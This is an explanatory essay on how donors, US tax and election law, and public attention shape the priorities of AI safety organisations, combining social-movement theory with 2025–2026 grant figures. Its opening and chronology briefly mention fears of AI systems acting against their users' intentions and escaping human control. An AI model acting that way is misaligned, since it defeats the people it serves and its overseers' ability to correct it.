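# How public attention and funding shape the priorities of AI safety organisations and campaigns

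## The organisations, their funders and the ways they can act

AI safety organisations exist mainly to reduce severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence through research, policy work or campaigning. The harms they worry about include people using AI to make biological weapons or attack computer networks, and AI systems acting against their users' intentions and escaping human control. In the 2000s, a few small research groups made up nearly the whole field. By 2026, it also included policy institutes, lobbyists, protesters and committees that spent money on US congressional elections. A small number of wealthy donors funded much of the field. People in the field disagree about how much this money and the public attention that AI attracted after 2022 shaped the organisations' priorities, and how much the organisations followed their own judgement.

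The field's boundaries are partly a matter of convention. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*, a survey of grant databases last updated in January 2025, includes research on the risks of advanced AI, including human extinction, but excludes work on jobs, fairness, privacy and disinformation. Safety teams at companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI do much of the same research. The companies themselves are not AI safety organisations in this sense, because they exist to build and sell AI, but they fund some of these organisations and are the targets of others.

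### The kinds of organisation

Redwood Research, in Berkeley, California, does alignment research, which is technical work on making AI systems do what their developers and users intend. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a policy institute that grew out of Oxford University, studies what governments and companies should do about advanced AI. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in Washington, lobbies Congress for some AI bills and against others. PauseAI, a movement that began in the Netherlands in 2023, holds protests calling for a halt to training the most powerful AI systems.

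Advocacy is any work meant to change what the public, lawmakers or companies do, including lobbying and protest. Policy institutes are hard to classify as either research or advocacy groups, because a paper on chip exports can be both scholarship and an attempt to change the rules.

Election committees joined the field late. The non-profit Public First Action has ties to three of them, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026): Defending Our Values supports Republicans, Jobs and Democracy supports Democrats, and Public First PAC supports candidates of both parties. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) distinguishes these committees from the "AI Populists", a faction that also wants AI regulation but thinks the problem is who controls AI, not the technology. The AI Populists draw on tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors. A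 widely used tracker of campaign spending labels both groups "pro-safety".

The largest grantmaker is Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. It began as a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, and became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Good Ventures has no staff, according to Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, so Coefficient Giving does most of the work of finding and judging applicants. When it changed its name, Coefficient Giving (2025) explained that it now also advised many other major donors. Good Ventures is still its most important donor, and in *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, Coefficient Giving staff expected to direct about $1 billion of the foundation's money to AI grants in 2026.

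### What US law lets each of them do

An American organisation's legal form settles which of these activities it may take up, and also who can afford to pay for them.

| Legal form | Can donors deduct gifts? | Lobbying | Election work | What a private foundation may pay for |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 501(c)(3) public charity | Yes | Limited | None for or against a candidate | Research, general costs, and the non-lobbying part of a project |
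| 501(c)(4) social welfare organisation | Generally no | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Some, but not as the main activity | Charitable work only, under close reporting rules |
| Super PAC | No | Not its function | Unlimited spending, independent of candidates | Nothing |

Most American research groups and policy institutes are 501(c)(3) charities, named after the section of the tax code that describes them. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a guide written for Congress by a legislative attorney, summarises the main rules for them. A charity that endorses a candidate or contributes anything to a campaign may lose its tax exemption. It may publish a voter guide that shows no preference, but the Internal Revenue Service can treat a guide as biased if it covers only the issues the charity cares about, so a guide to candidates'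 views on AI alone would be risky.

Lobbying must be "no substantial part" of a charity's work, and a charity can choose to have the IRS measure that on a fixed scale. The scale allows it to spend on lobbying 20 per cent of its first $500,000 of yearly spending, 15 per cent of the next $500,000, 10 per cent of the next $500,000 and 5 per cent of the rest, up to a total of $1 million. A group that spends $1.5 million a year can therefore use $225,000, or 15 per cent, for lobbying. A charity reaches the $1 million limit when its yearly spending reaches $17 million. One that spends $40 million can use only 2.5 per cent of it for lobbying, so the biggest research institutes can devote the smallest share of their spending to lobbying on this scale. Grassroots lobbying, which means appealing to the public to press for or against legislation, may take up at most a quarter of the allowance. A charity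 that overspends pays a 25 per cent tax on the excess, and it loses its exemption if it normally spends more than one and a half times the allowance.

Few eligible charities choose the scale; Chung cites an estimate of under 2 per cent. The others face a looser test, in which courts weigh how much time a group spends on lobbying and how important lobbying is to its purpose. Courts have let charities keep their status when lobbying made up between 5 and 20 per cent of their spending, but no percentage is guaranteed to be safe.

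These limits leave charities more freedom than they seem to, because "lobbying" in tax law means attempts to influence legislation. It does not include non-partisan research, testimony requested by a committee, or meetings with government departments about matters other than legislation. Charities can also warn the public about AI in general terms, but articles that urge readers to act on a general policy position can count as lobbying even if they name no bill.

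A 501(c)(4) may devote all its activity to lobbying. It may also campaign in elections, as long as that is not its primary activity, but "primary" has no precise definition. The IRS proposed clearer rules on political activity in 2013, dropped them after a record number of public comments, and has since been unable to write new ones because Congress won't fund the work. The drawback of a 501(c)(4) is that gifts to it are not tax-deductible. For a donor whose deduction is worth 35 cents on the dollar, a $100 gift costs $65 if it goes to a charity and $100 if it goes to a 501(c)(4).

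An organisation can receive tax-deductible gifts and still lobby beyond the limit on charities by setting up two separate bodies. In *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington* (1983), the Supreme Court upheld that limit, partly because a group could lobby through a 501(c)(4) and take deductible gifts for its other work through a separate 501(c)(3). The Center for AI Safety, a research charity, has a sister 501(c)(4), the Center for AI Safety Action Fund.

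Super PACs date from court rulings in 2010. The Congressional Research Service's *Super PACs in Federal Elections* explains that they may raise and spend unlimited amounts to elect or defeat federal candidates, but may not give money to candidates or parties and must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). Individuals, companies and unions may contribute to them, but foreign nationals and federal contractors may not, according to the FEC's *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

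A 501(c)(4) can also contribute, and it need not name its own donors, so voters see only the non-profit's name. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) calls election spending from hidden sources by its usual name, "dark money". Groups on both sides of the AI debate have such non-profits. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million to its super PACs from donors it would not identify. Anthropic, its only publicly known donor at the time, had given on condition that the money not be used to influence federal elections.

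### Why foundation money reaches research more easily

A private foundation is a 501(c)(3) organisation whose money comes from few sources, often one family, and Congress sets stricter rules for it than for a public charity. If it spends money on lobbying, it generally pays a tax of 20 per cent of the sum, and a further 100 per cent if it does not correct the spending in time. The IRS's *Private foundation taxable expenditures* also lists spending to influence a specific election. A foundation can give a research charity a grant for research without incurring these taxes.

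A foundation can legally make grants to a 501(c)(4), but the process is laborious. The foundation must take on what the IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* calls "expenditure responsibility", which means looking into the recipient's history and managers before paying, collecting yearly reports on how the money was spent, and reporting the grant in detail to the IRS. The recipient must agree in writing not to use the money to influence legislation or the outcome of an election. So a foundation can pay a lobbying group to write a study, but it cannot pay the group to lobby.

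A public charity can spend foundation money on lobbying, within the charity's own limit, under rules that depend on the type of grant. The charity may spend a general support grant on any of its work. Under the IRS's *General support grants to public charities*, the foundation owes no tax if the charity spends such a grant on lobbying, provided that the foundation did not earmark it for that purpose. A project grant pays for one piece of work. The IRS's *Specific project grants* limits what a foundation may give in a year to the part of the project's budget that is not for lobbying. If a charity plans a $500,000 project on AI liability law and expects to spend $100,000 of that on lobbying, a foundation may give up to $400,000.

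General support also lets a charity's leaders decide what to do next, at least until they need a renewal, whereas a project grant pays for work they have agreed with the funder in advance.

Many foundations are more cautious than they have to be. Alliance for Justice complains in *How Can Foundations Support Policy Change* that foundations often write a ban on lobbying into their grants to public charities, although the law requires one only in grants to other bodies, such as 501(c)(4)s. The law also lets foundations pay charities for campaigning that falls outside the definition of lobbying. Tax rules can explain why foundations don't fund super PACs. They explain much less well why a foundation turns down a charity that organises peaceful protests or makes films about AI risk, so the foundation's own preferences must be part of the reason.

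These restrictions don't apply to donors who give as individuals. The people behind a foundation can give their own money to a lobbying group or a super PAC, though the gift isn't tax-deductible and a super PAC must publicly disclose their names.

### A short chronology

- 2000s and early 2010s: small research groups live on gifts from individuals. The best known, later called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, starts in 2000.
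- 2015: Elon Musk gives $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology. The team that will become Coefficient Giving makes its first AI grants.
- 2019: the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, begins to make grants.
- 2022: the FTX Future Fund opens in February and shuts in November, when the cryptocurrency exchange behind it goes bankrupt. OpenAI releases ChatGPT on 30 November.
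- 2023: in March the Future of Life Institute publishes an open letter that calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. In May the Center for AI Safety publishes a one-sentence statement, with the heads of leading AI companies among its signatories, that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war.
- 2024: California's legislature passes SB 1047, a bill on the safety of the largest models, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoes it in September. In December senators from both parties introduce a federal bill on extreme risks from AI.
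- 2025: California and New York enact narrower laws on the most advanced models. In December President Trump signs an executive order against state regulation of AI.
- February 2026: Anthropic (2026) reports that attackers already use AI to automate cyberattacks, warns that powerful systems can take harmful actions outside their users' control, and announces its gift to Public First Action.
- November 2026: Democrats win control of Congress in midterm elections in which, according to Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, opposition to AI data centres helped shape key races.

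### The question of cause

An organisation's priorities are what it uses its staff and money for, which may differ from what it says matters. If an institute's director calls for an international treaty in every interview but its budget goes almost entirely on testing models, its priority is testing. The question is whether an organisation would have used its staff and money differently if the available funding or public attention had been different but its staff and beliefs about AI had stayed the same.

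Public attention, evidence about the technology, staff and funding tend to change together, so nobody can directly observe which of them changed an organisation's priorities. ChatGPT made the public notice AI, but it also gave researchers new evidence of how fast the technology was moving, drew recruits with backgrounds in politics and the press, and gave donors a reason to act. A research institute that opened a Washington office in 2023 could have done so for any of these reasons, and its own director might not know which one mattered most. Each factor can also cause the others. A grant pays for new staff, for example, and they bring their own views. AI safety organisations produced the open letters of 2023, so the field itself generated some of the attention that may have changed it.

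Funders can also change what the field does without changing any organisation's priorities. If a funder stops supporting a research group and doubles its grant to a lobbying group that already shared the funder's views, the field does more lobbying, though neither group has changed its mind. This is selection, as distinct from steering, in which a group alters its own work to win or keep a grant. Grant totals by topic look the same in both cases, but only steering means that an organisation gave up its own judgement.

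The most relevant measure of public attention is salience, which is how important people think an issue is compared with others. Anthropic cited a poll in which 69 per cent of Americans thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, but people can hold that opinion without giving AI much thought. A measure closer to salience comes from the midterms. *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but that more voters named other concerns, such as government corruption and the cost of living.

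The most useful cases are the rare ones in which only one of the four causes changed. FTX's bankruptcy would have been close to a natural experiment on the effect of money, since it removed a large funder almost overnight for reasons unrelated to AI, but ChatGPT came out nineteen days later, which makes the effects of the two events hard to separate.

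## What theories of social movements and philanthropy predict

Social scientists have tried for decades to separate the effects of money, attention and conviction on other movements, especially the American civil rights movement. They disagree about which comes first. Their theories therefore imply different predictions about AI safety organisations, and evidence could disprove some of these predictions.

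### Money and the growth of movements

Until the 1970s, most American sociologists explained movements by grievances: people grew angry, came to share an explanation of their troubles, and organised. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, doubted this because several studies had found little connection between how deprived people were and whether they protested. They assumed that any society has enough discontent to supply a movement, and that money and labour determine which movements grow. Their theory, resource mobilisation, treats a movement's organisations like firms in an industry, which compete for people's spare time and money and put their own survival first. One of their examples was the campaign for Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. Older people joined groups to lobby for it only after the bill was before Congress,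 and a lobbying group created by the AFL-CIO, a union federation, organised them.

McCarthy and Zald used the term "conscience constituents" for people who support a cause without standing to gain from it directly. Because rich people have the most money to spare and the fewest grievances of their own, the theory predicts that organisations will form where a cause has wealthy sympathisers, even if the people with the grievance have no money. Donors who fear human extinction don't quite fit the definition, since preventing it would also save their own lives. But AI safety resembles the movements McCarthy and Zald had in mind because it relies more on a few rich supporters than on a large membership.

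If the theory holds for AI safety, new organisations should appear when sympathetic donors become richer, even in years when the public takes little notice of AI. Many new groups forming without rich backers would be evidence against it.

McCarthy and Zald also expected organisations with larger incomes to employ more professional staff, and newcomers to crowded fields to adopt narrower goals. They thought George Wiley had presented the National Welfare Rights Organization as a group for black welfare recipients partly because other civil rights organisations already covered related issues. By the same logic, a new AI institute might work only on biological weapons because older institutes cover everything else, even if no funder had asked it to.

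In 1986, the sociologists Craig Jenkins and Craig Eckert tested the theory on the civil rights movement by combining newspaper reports of protests with data on funding. Black Americans mobilised first and outside money followed, according to *Organizational Issues* (2014), a set of lecture slides that covers the study. So outside donors did not start the movement, though they could still have shaped it. *Soc 924*, an annotated reading list for a sociology course, adds that elite money went mostly to moderate organisations.

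Some scholars argue that this kind of patronage tames a movement by paying it to moderate its demands. Others argue that it professionalises the movement, so that salaried staff and lawyers pursue the same aims by quieter methods. If an AI group demanded a ban on superintelligence before its first large grant and asks only for voluntary testing afterwards, the grant may have tamed it. If the group still demands the ban but has replaced its marches with lobbyists, professionalisation is the better description. Neither theory explains a group that changed before it received the money. Jenkins and Eckert's finding about moderates also fits a simpler explanation, that donors chose groups that were already moderate and did not change them.

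### Dependence and capture

Resource dependence theory explains why a group might give way to a funder. It builds on the sociologist Richard Emerson's 1962 principle that B's power over A equals A's dependence on B. The lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power* explain that this dependence is a matter of how much A wants something from B that it cannot get from anyone else. *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978) applied this kind of reasoning to whole organisations, and treated the concentration and availability of resources as basic components of outside control.

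An institute that gets $1.6 million of its $2 million annual income from one foundation would lose 80 per cent of its income if that foundation withdrew. An institute of the same size that gets $400,000 from each of five funders would lose 20 per cent if one withdrew. The first institute therefore has much more reason to accept a funder's suggestions. The theory would be wrong about AI safety if groups with many funders changed their plans to suit one of them as often as groups with one main funder do. The number of funders can be misleading, though, because Coefficient Giving advises many other donors, and an institute with five funders may in practice depend on one team of advisers.

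Francis's *The Price of Civil Rights* (2019) describes a stronger form of control called movement capture, in which private funders use their money to influence what civil rights organisations decide to do. A funder can tie its grant to a new goal or make one of the group's existing issues a higher priority. Francis expects capture mostly when a group is young and funders are scarce, or when the group is in financial trouble.

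Francis examines the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), which in the 1910s and 1920s campaigned mainly against lynching and mob violence. Its biggest funder was the American Fund for Public Service, better known as the Garland Fund, which a young heir had endowed with his million-dollar inheritance. When the fund began in 1922, its policy was to let grantees set their own direction, and its first grants to the NAACP, of $2,500 and $865.50, supported the campaign for a federal anti-lynching law.

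In May 1929, the fund's board stopped accepting applications and decided to pay only for projects that its own members or committees sponsored. That October, its committee on black civil rights proposed a campaign costing about $300,000. The smallest item in the budget was $10,000 for work against lynching. The next version proposed $100,000 of lawsuits, left out racial violence and put education first. Walter White of the NAACP drafted it after repeated prompting from the fund's treasurer, Morris Ernst, and told Ernst that he had "no pride of authorship". The board approved the plan in 1930 by six votes to five. The Depression then reduced the fund's assets, and by 1934 the plan covered only education. The lawsuits that followed led to *Brown v. Board of Education*, the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools.

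Francis also coded the topics in NAACP board minutes from 1911 to 1940. Racial violence received the most attention every year until 1931, after which attention to education rose sharply. The letters between White and Ernst are better evidence of capture than the minutes, because a board that has just won a grant for school lawsuits will naturally spend more time discussing schools.

Other scholars think the NAACP changed issues strategically, to survive when money was short. Francis agrees that this is part of the explanation but objects that it leaves out how little room black leaders had to bargain with white funders. Both accounts describe steering, because the NAACP changed its work to get the money, but they differ over how freely it chose to do so.

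The fund's committee poses a more serious challenge to the idea of capture, because one of its three members was James Weldon Johnson, a leader of the NAACP. Witt once argued that the NAACP had co-opted the fund, but now prefers the term "mutual remaking" because the fund brought black organisations and labour unions together and each learned from the other (*Ten Arguments in The Radical Fund (Part 2)*, 2025). Still, White's letters make it unlikely that the NAACP would have chosen the same plan if the money had been unconditional. A claim of capture in AI safety would need similar evidence, and it would fail if a group's own documents showed that it wanted the new agenda before the funder raised it.

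Witt also doubts that tax law changes a movement's tactics as much as critics suppose. Witt's argument is about lawsuits, but it applies equally to AI research and lobbying. The donor in the earlier example saves 35 cents on each dollar given to a research charity. If that donor thinks research and lobbying are useful only in equal amounts, $165 will pay for $100 of each. Without the deduction, it would pay for $82.50 of each, so the deduction increases spending on both without changing the mix. A donor who thinks a dollar of research does as much good as a dollar of lobbying would instead give only to research. Witt allows that tax incentives can favour one faction when a movement disagrees about the right mix, as people in AI safety do.

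### Public attention

The economist Anthony Downs proposed in 1972 that public interest in a problem passes through five stages. At first, experts worry about the problem but the public hasn't noticed it. Then an event alarms people, who are confident that society can solve the problem. Next, they learn what they would have to give up to solve it. In Simonpoli's (2023) summary of the theory, interest then falls because some people lose heart, others feel threatened by the changes required and others get bored. Finally, the problem enters what Downs called a "twilight realm", in which interest returns only now and then.

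Downs relied on his impressions of the environmental debate. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, looked for the same pattern in 2,071 changes to US federal agencies between 1933 and 1982, such as the creation, replacement or abolition of a bureau. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Across five areas, including defence and welfare, activity averaged 66 per cent higher after the peak than before it. A burst of attention therefore seems to produce institutions that outlast it, though the study measured government activity rather than public interest, and an agency can keep working long after that interest has faded.

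If AI safety follows the cycle, concern will fall after the burst that began with ChatGPT, even if the risks remain, and groups that depend on small donations from the public will shrink too. McCarthy and Zald similarly predicted that organisations whose supporters never meet one another and know the cause mainly through the media would have unstable incomes and spend a larger share of them on publicity. A research institute with a three-year foundation grant should be much less affected.

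Downs's theory is hard to refute because he did not say how long each stage lasts. AI still mattered to many US voters in the 2026 midterms, but a defender of Downs can reply that the decline has not begun. The prediction is testable only with a time limit, such as salience falling by half within five years of its peak.

Attention may also affect the timing of an organisation's work more than its content. The political scientist John Kingdon argued in 1984 that governments act when officials recognise a problem, somebody has a workable proposal, and the political mood is favourable, all at the same time. These moments, which he called policy windows, may close quickly, so specialists often write their proposals years ahead and wait for a problem that suits them. An institute that designed a licensing scheme for AI developers in 2021 and began to lobby for it in 2023 would fit this theory.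 If most organisations wrote their main proposals only after the public became interested, then attention changed their goals as well as their timing.

The attention one group attracts can also change how outsiders treat another. In *Radical Flank Effects*, Haines uses the title phrase for the ways radicals' actions help or harm the reputation and effectiveness of moderates. Whether a group is radical depends on how legitimate outsiders consider its aims, language and tactics, so a call to halt AI training is radical only while officials, donors or journalists see it that way.

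Haines (1984) tracked the income of civil rights organisations from 1957 to 1970 and, as *Organizational Issues* reports, concluded that militancy by radicals had increased funding for moderates. *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions* (Morgan, 1990) explains that Haines measured income from outside sources, including foundations, companies, churches, unions and the government. Rising wealth may explain part of the increase, since McCarthy and Zald would predict that richer Americans had more to give to every movement. But a general rise in giving should have helped militants too, so it is more useful to compare moderates with militants in the same years. Income is also a poor measure of whether moderates won the laws they wanted.

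The helpful version of the theory predicts that moderate AI institutes will receive more money, or more invitations from officials, after disruptive protests by groups such as PauseAI, while the harmful version predicts less money or fewer invitations. Because the theory allows either result, researchers can disprove it only if they commit to one prediction beforehand, as they can in an experiment.

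### Selection, steering and anticipation

Most of these theories concern what money or attention does to a group. Suppose a funder gives $1 million a year to each of ten groups, five doing research and five doing advocacy, and comes to prefer research. The funder can change the whole field as much by selecting which groups to support as by steering what each group does.

Suppose a field has five research groups and five advocacy groups, and a funder wants more research. Under selection, the funder drops three advocacy groups, which close, and funds three new research groups whose founders had always wanted to do research. Under steering, it tells three of the advocacy groups that research proposals would have a better chance of funding, and they switch to research. In both cases the field ends up with eight research groups and two advocacy groups, and $8 million of its $10 million goes to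 research.

Unlike totals by topic, records that name the recipients help to tell the two apart, because three names disappear under selection and none do under steering. Even so, three groups that moved from advocacy to research may have changed their minds after learning something new about AI. To rule that out, an investigator needs dated documents:

- drafts and board minutes from before the group spoke to the funder
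- the funder's comments on those drafts
- applications that the funder rejected, and what the group proposed next
- budgets that show how the group spent any general support.

Francis could trace the NAACP's change of direction because the papers of both the NAACP and its funder survived. A group's later behaviour can also help show why it changed. A group that switched to research only to keep its grant should return to advocacy once another donor offers money without conditions, whereas one that came to believe in research should continue with it.

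Anticipation is harder to detect, because the group never proposes what it expects the funder to refuse. For example, a director might have two ideas, a study of how companies test their models and a protest campaign outside their offices. The director assumes that the funder would reject the campaign, applies only for the study and gets the money. The grant database then shows one successful application and no refusal, and the funder may not know that it influenced anything. If three of the ten groups had begun this way, as research groups whose founders would have preferred advocacy, the field could have had its eight research groups from the start, without the funder closing a group or asking one to change.

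Johnson may have tailored his 1924 advice to the Garland Fund to suit its board. His memo put the campaign against lynching first among five recommendations and a fairer share of school funding last. Francis believes that he included schools to appeal to the board's known interest in education, but Johnson may simply have wanted better schools, and we can't determine his motive from the memo alone.

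Interviews and abandoned plans can reveal some cases in which groups anticipated a funder's preferences, though a director may be reluctant to admit this while the group still depends on the funder's money. The arrival of a new funder with different preferences offers a better test. If existing research groups send it proposals for advocacy within a few months, they probably already had those ideas and held them back. If the proposals come mainly from newly founded groups, selection is the more likely explanation.

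### Predictions and the evidence that bears on them

| Theory | Prediction about AI safety organisations | Evidence that would bear on it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Resource mobilisation | New groups follow growth in donors' wealth more closely than growth in public concern | Founding dates, first funders, donors' wealth and polls by year |
| Resource dependence | Groups with one main funder change their plans to suit a funder more often than groups with many | Each funder's share of income, and work plans before and after funders changed course |
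| Taming by patrons | Demands become more modest after the first large grant | Dated policy demands and grant dates |
| Professionalisation by patrons | Demands stay the same, but paid staff and lobbying replace volunteers and protest | Staff lists, budgets and records of protests |
| Movement capture | A young or poor group adopts an agenda that its funder proposed first | Drafts, letters and board minutes from both sides |
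| Issue-attention cycle | Salience falls after its peak, and so does the income of groups that rely on small gifts | Repeated polls and the number of small donations by month |
| Policy windows | Groups promote proposals that they wrote before public interest rose | Dates of first drafts, compared with dates of lobbying |
| Radical flank effects (helpful version) | Moderate groups gain money or access after others protest | Moderates' and militants' income, and officials' meeting records, around protest dates |

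## What grant records show about who pays for what

Many funders of AI safety publish the name of each recipient, the amount and the year. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) combines these lists with funders' public statements and some guesses. Manifund, a website through which donors fund small projects, is itself one of the thirteen funders in the bulletin's table. As of 1 November 2026, the table totals $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion for 2026. Spending was far lower in earlier years, at about $9 million in 2017 and $40 million in 2019, according to estimates collected in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation*.

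| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Where the 2026 figure comes from |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient Giving | $409m | $1,000m | Its planned giving for catastrophic risks |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250m | Manifund's estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60m | $200m | A target on a hiring page that Longview has since removed |
| Macroscopic | $30m | $100m | The most it plans to give to all its causes |
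| Astralis Foundation | No figure | $100m | Its target for the end of the year |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) | $35m | $64m | Recommendations from its main 2026 round |
| Lightcone Commons | $0 | $45m | Its forecast for its first round |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | $15m | $40m | Private messages to Manifund |
| Five smaller funders | $17m | $53m | Mostly estimates |

### How firm the totals are

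Coefficient Giving's $409 million for 2025 combines two of its funds. Its AI fund made 189 grants worth $324.3 million, and its fund for global catastrophic risks in general made 43 worth $85 million. Some of the $85 million probably paid for work on other dangers, such as pandemics. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives a different total, $351 million, for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", and counts biosecurity separately. That description leaves out AI policy, so the two totals may not cover the same work.

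Coefficient committed $168 million to the same three kinds of work in 2024 and was on track to commit over $1 billion in 2026. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Its public database lags far behind these commitments. At the start of November, it listed only $287 million in 2026 grants from the two funds and omitted the largest AI safety grant Coefficient had ever made.

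A commitment is also different from a payment. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, expected the organisation to give away $2 billion in 2026, about half of it to global health charities recommended by GiveWell, according to TNW's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026). That would leave roughly $1 billion for AI, biosecurity, farm animal welfare and everything else, which is too little if AI alone takes more than $1 billion. Most likely, some of the AI grants run for several years and Berger was counting money differently.

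The figures for the other funders are less reliable. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, but it had not published a list of recipients by November. Longview mostly advises wealthy donors on where to give. An earlier version of the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* estimated Longview's 2026 giving by doubling the growth in a running total on Longview's website, which rose from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June. That method gives about $354 million, but the November table lists $200 million.

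Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, also gives to animal welfare, so AI safety will get all of its $100 million only if every other cause gets nothing. Astralis, which pools money from more than a dozen donors, had raised over $60 million for 2026 by August. It has no figure for 2025, but it gave out more than $30 million in its first eighteen months.

The table counts some money twice. Coefficient gave the training organisation BlueDot Impact $25.6 million for general support over three years, and BlueDot now makes small grants of its own. Astralis Foundation and Macroscopic jointly ran *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call for proposals worth about $10 million on what countries other than the United States and China can do about AI. The table counts that money only once if each funder includes only its own share in its total, but neither publishes enough detail to check.

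The table also omits some funders altogether, including the Future of Life Institute, which made eight grants worth $7.1 million in 2025, and Founders Pledge, which lists $500,000 for one team at the research group FAR.AI. AI companies' spending on their own safety research is missing too. The *Overview* once put this at about $32 million a year for four companies, by estimating the size of each safety team and assuming that an employee costs twice their salary. Anthropic had 164 employees at the time, so the true figure must now be far higher.

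### How concentrated the money is

In 2025, Coefficient gave $409 million of the $566 million in the table, or 72 per cent. Its share is expected to fall to 54 per cent in 2026, because its giving grows about two and a half times while everyone else's grows more than fivefold.

One funder's share doesn't show whether the rest of the money comes from one other funder or twenty. Economists account for this by calculating the effective number of funders, which is the number of equal-sized funders that would produce the same concentration. They square every funder's share, add the squares and divide one by the sum. If five funders each give a fifth, each squared share is 0.04, the sum is 0.2 and the effective number is five. If one of the five gives 90 per cent and the others give 2.5 per cent each, the sum is about 0.81 and the effective number is about 1.2.

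| | 2025 | 2026 (expected) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coefficient's share | 0.722 | 0.540 |
| Coefficient's share squared | 0.522 | 0.292 |
| All other squared shares, added together | 0.019 | 0.038 |
| Sum | 0.541 | 0.330 |
| Effective number of funders | 1.8 | 3.0 |

A field with thirteen named funders was about as concentrated in 2025 as one with two equal funders, and in 2026 as one with about three. Both numbers depend on the guesses in the table, especially the 2026 number. If the OpenAI Foundation gives only the $130 million it has announced and Longview gives $75 million, the amount it directed to all causes in 2025, Coefficient's 2026 share is 62 per cent and the effective number of funders is 2.5. With the bulletin's older estimate for Longview, the share is 50 per cent and the effective number is 3.3. Adding all of Astralis's first $30 million to 2025 would still leave Coefficient's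 share for that year at 69 per cent. The field therefore seems to have become less concentrated, but the size of the change is uncertain.

The sum also treats every fund as an independent source, but some share a donor. Jaan Tallinn paid for all of SFF's 2025 round. In 2026, Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune supplies most of Coefficient's money, put in $29 million of the $63 million that SFF's main round recommended. He also offered about $5 million to the first round of Lightcone Commons, a new fund modelled on SFF. Counting this money with Coefficient's raises Coefficient's 2026 share only from 54 to 56 per cent, but an organisation that Coefficient turned down and SFF funded may still be funded partly by Moskovitz.

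Separate donors could also lose wealth at the same time. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that much of Tallinn's and Moskovitz's wealth depends on the value of AI companies.

Few people choose the grants. In *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, Hazell (2026) guessed in March that 30 to 60 people worldwide did this work. The $1.85 billion expected for 2026 would therefore average about $31 million to $62 million per person. Coefficient has since loosened its approval rules, so a typical grant needs the active agreement of only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. This makes individual judgement matter more and gives applicants fewer people to persuade.

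None of these figures shows how much an organisation depends on one funder, the concern of resource dependence theory. In *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*, FAR.AI announced more than $30 million in commitments during 2025 and named five main supporters, including Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and SFF. SFF recommended only $919,000 for FAR.AI that year, about 3 per cent of the total, and $719,000 of that depended on FAR.AI finding matching donations. The announcement doesn't break down the rest by funder. If most of it came from Coefficient, FAR.AI would be nearly as dependent as a group with a single funder, despite having five main supporters.

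### What SFF paid for in 2025

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) publishes the most detailed list of grants. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists 88 grants worth $34.33 million. In the S-process, several evaluators each estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each applicant. Jaan Tallinn decides how much to trust each evaluator, software converts the estimates into grant amounts, and Tallinn can then adjust those amounts.

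The table below sorts grants by what each recipient mainly does, because the list doesn't label them as research or advocacy. Other people would classify some of them differently.

| Main work of the recipient | Grants | Sum | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lobbying or campaigning | 6 | $3.9m | 11% |
| Research or analysis combined with efforts to persuade the public or officials | 5 | $6.2m | 18% |
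| Policy institutes | 10 | $5.3m | 15% |
| Technical research on AI | 14 | $5.4m | 16% |
| Training, recruitment and shared facilities | 7 | $2.4m | 7% |
| Biosecurity | 3 | $2.3m | 7% |
| Everything else | 43 | $8.9m | 26% |

The six advocacy groups are the AI Policy Institute, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, the Center for Humane Technology, the Secure AI Project, and Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. The five mixed cases are harder to classify: the AI Futures Project, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Palisade Research, the Civic AI Security Program and the Foundation for American Innovation. The AI Futures Project, which received the largest grant on the list ($2.0 million), writes detailed forecasts of how AI might develop that are research in method but reach a large public. Advocacy received 11 per cent of the money if none of the five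 mixed cases count as advocacy, and 29 per cent if all of them do. The last row of the table includes forecasting, journalism, philosophy and a fertility company.

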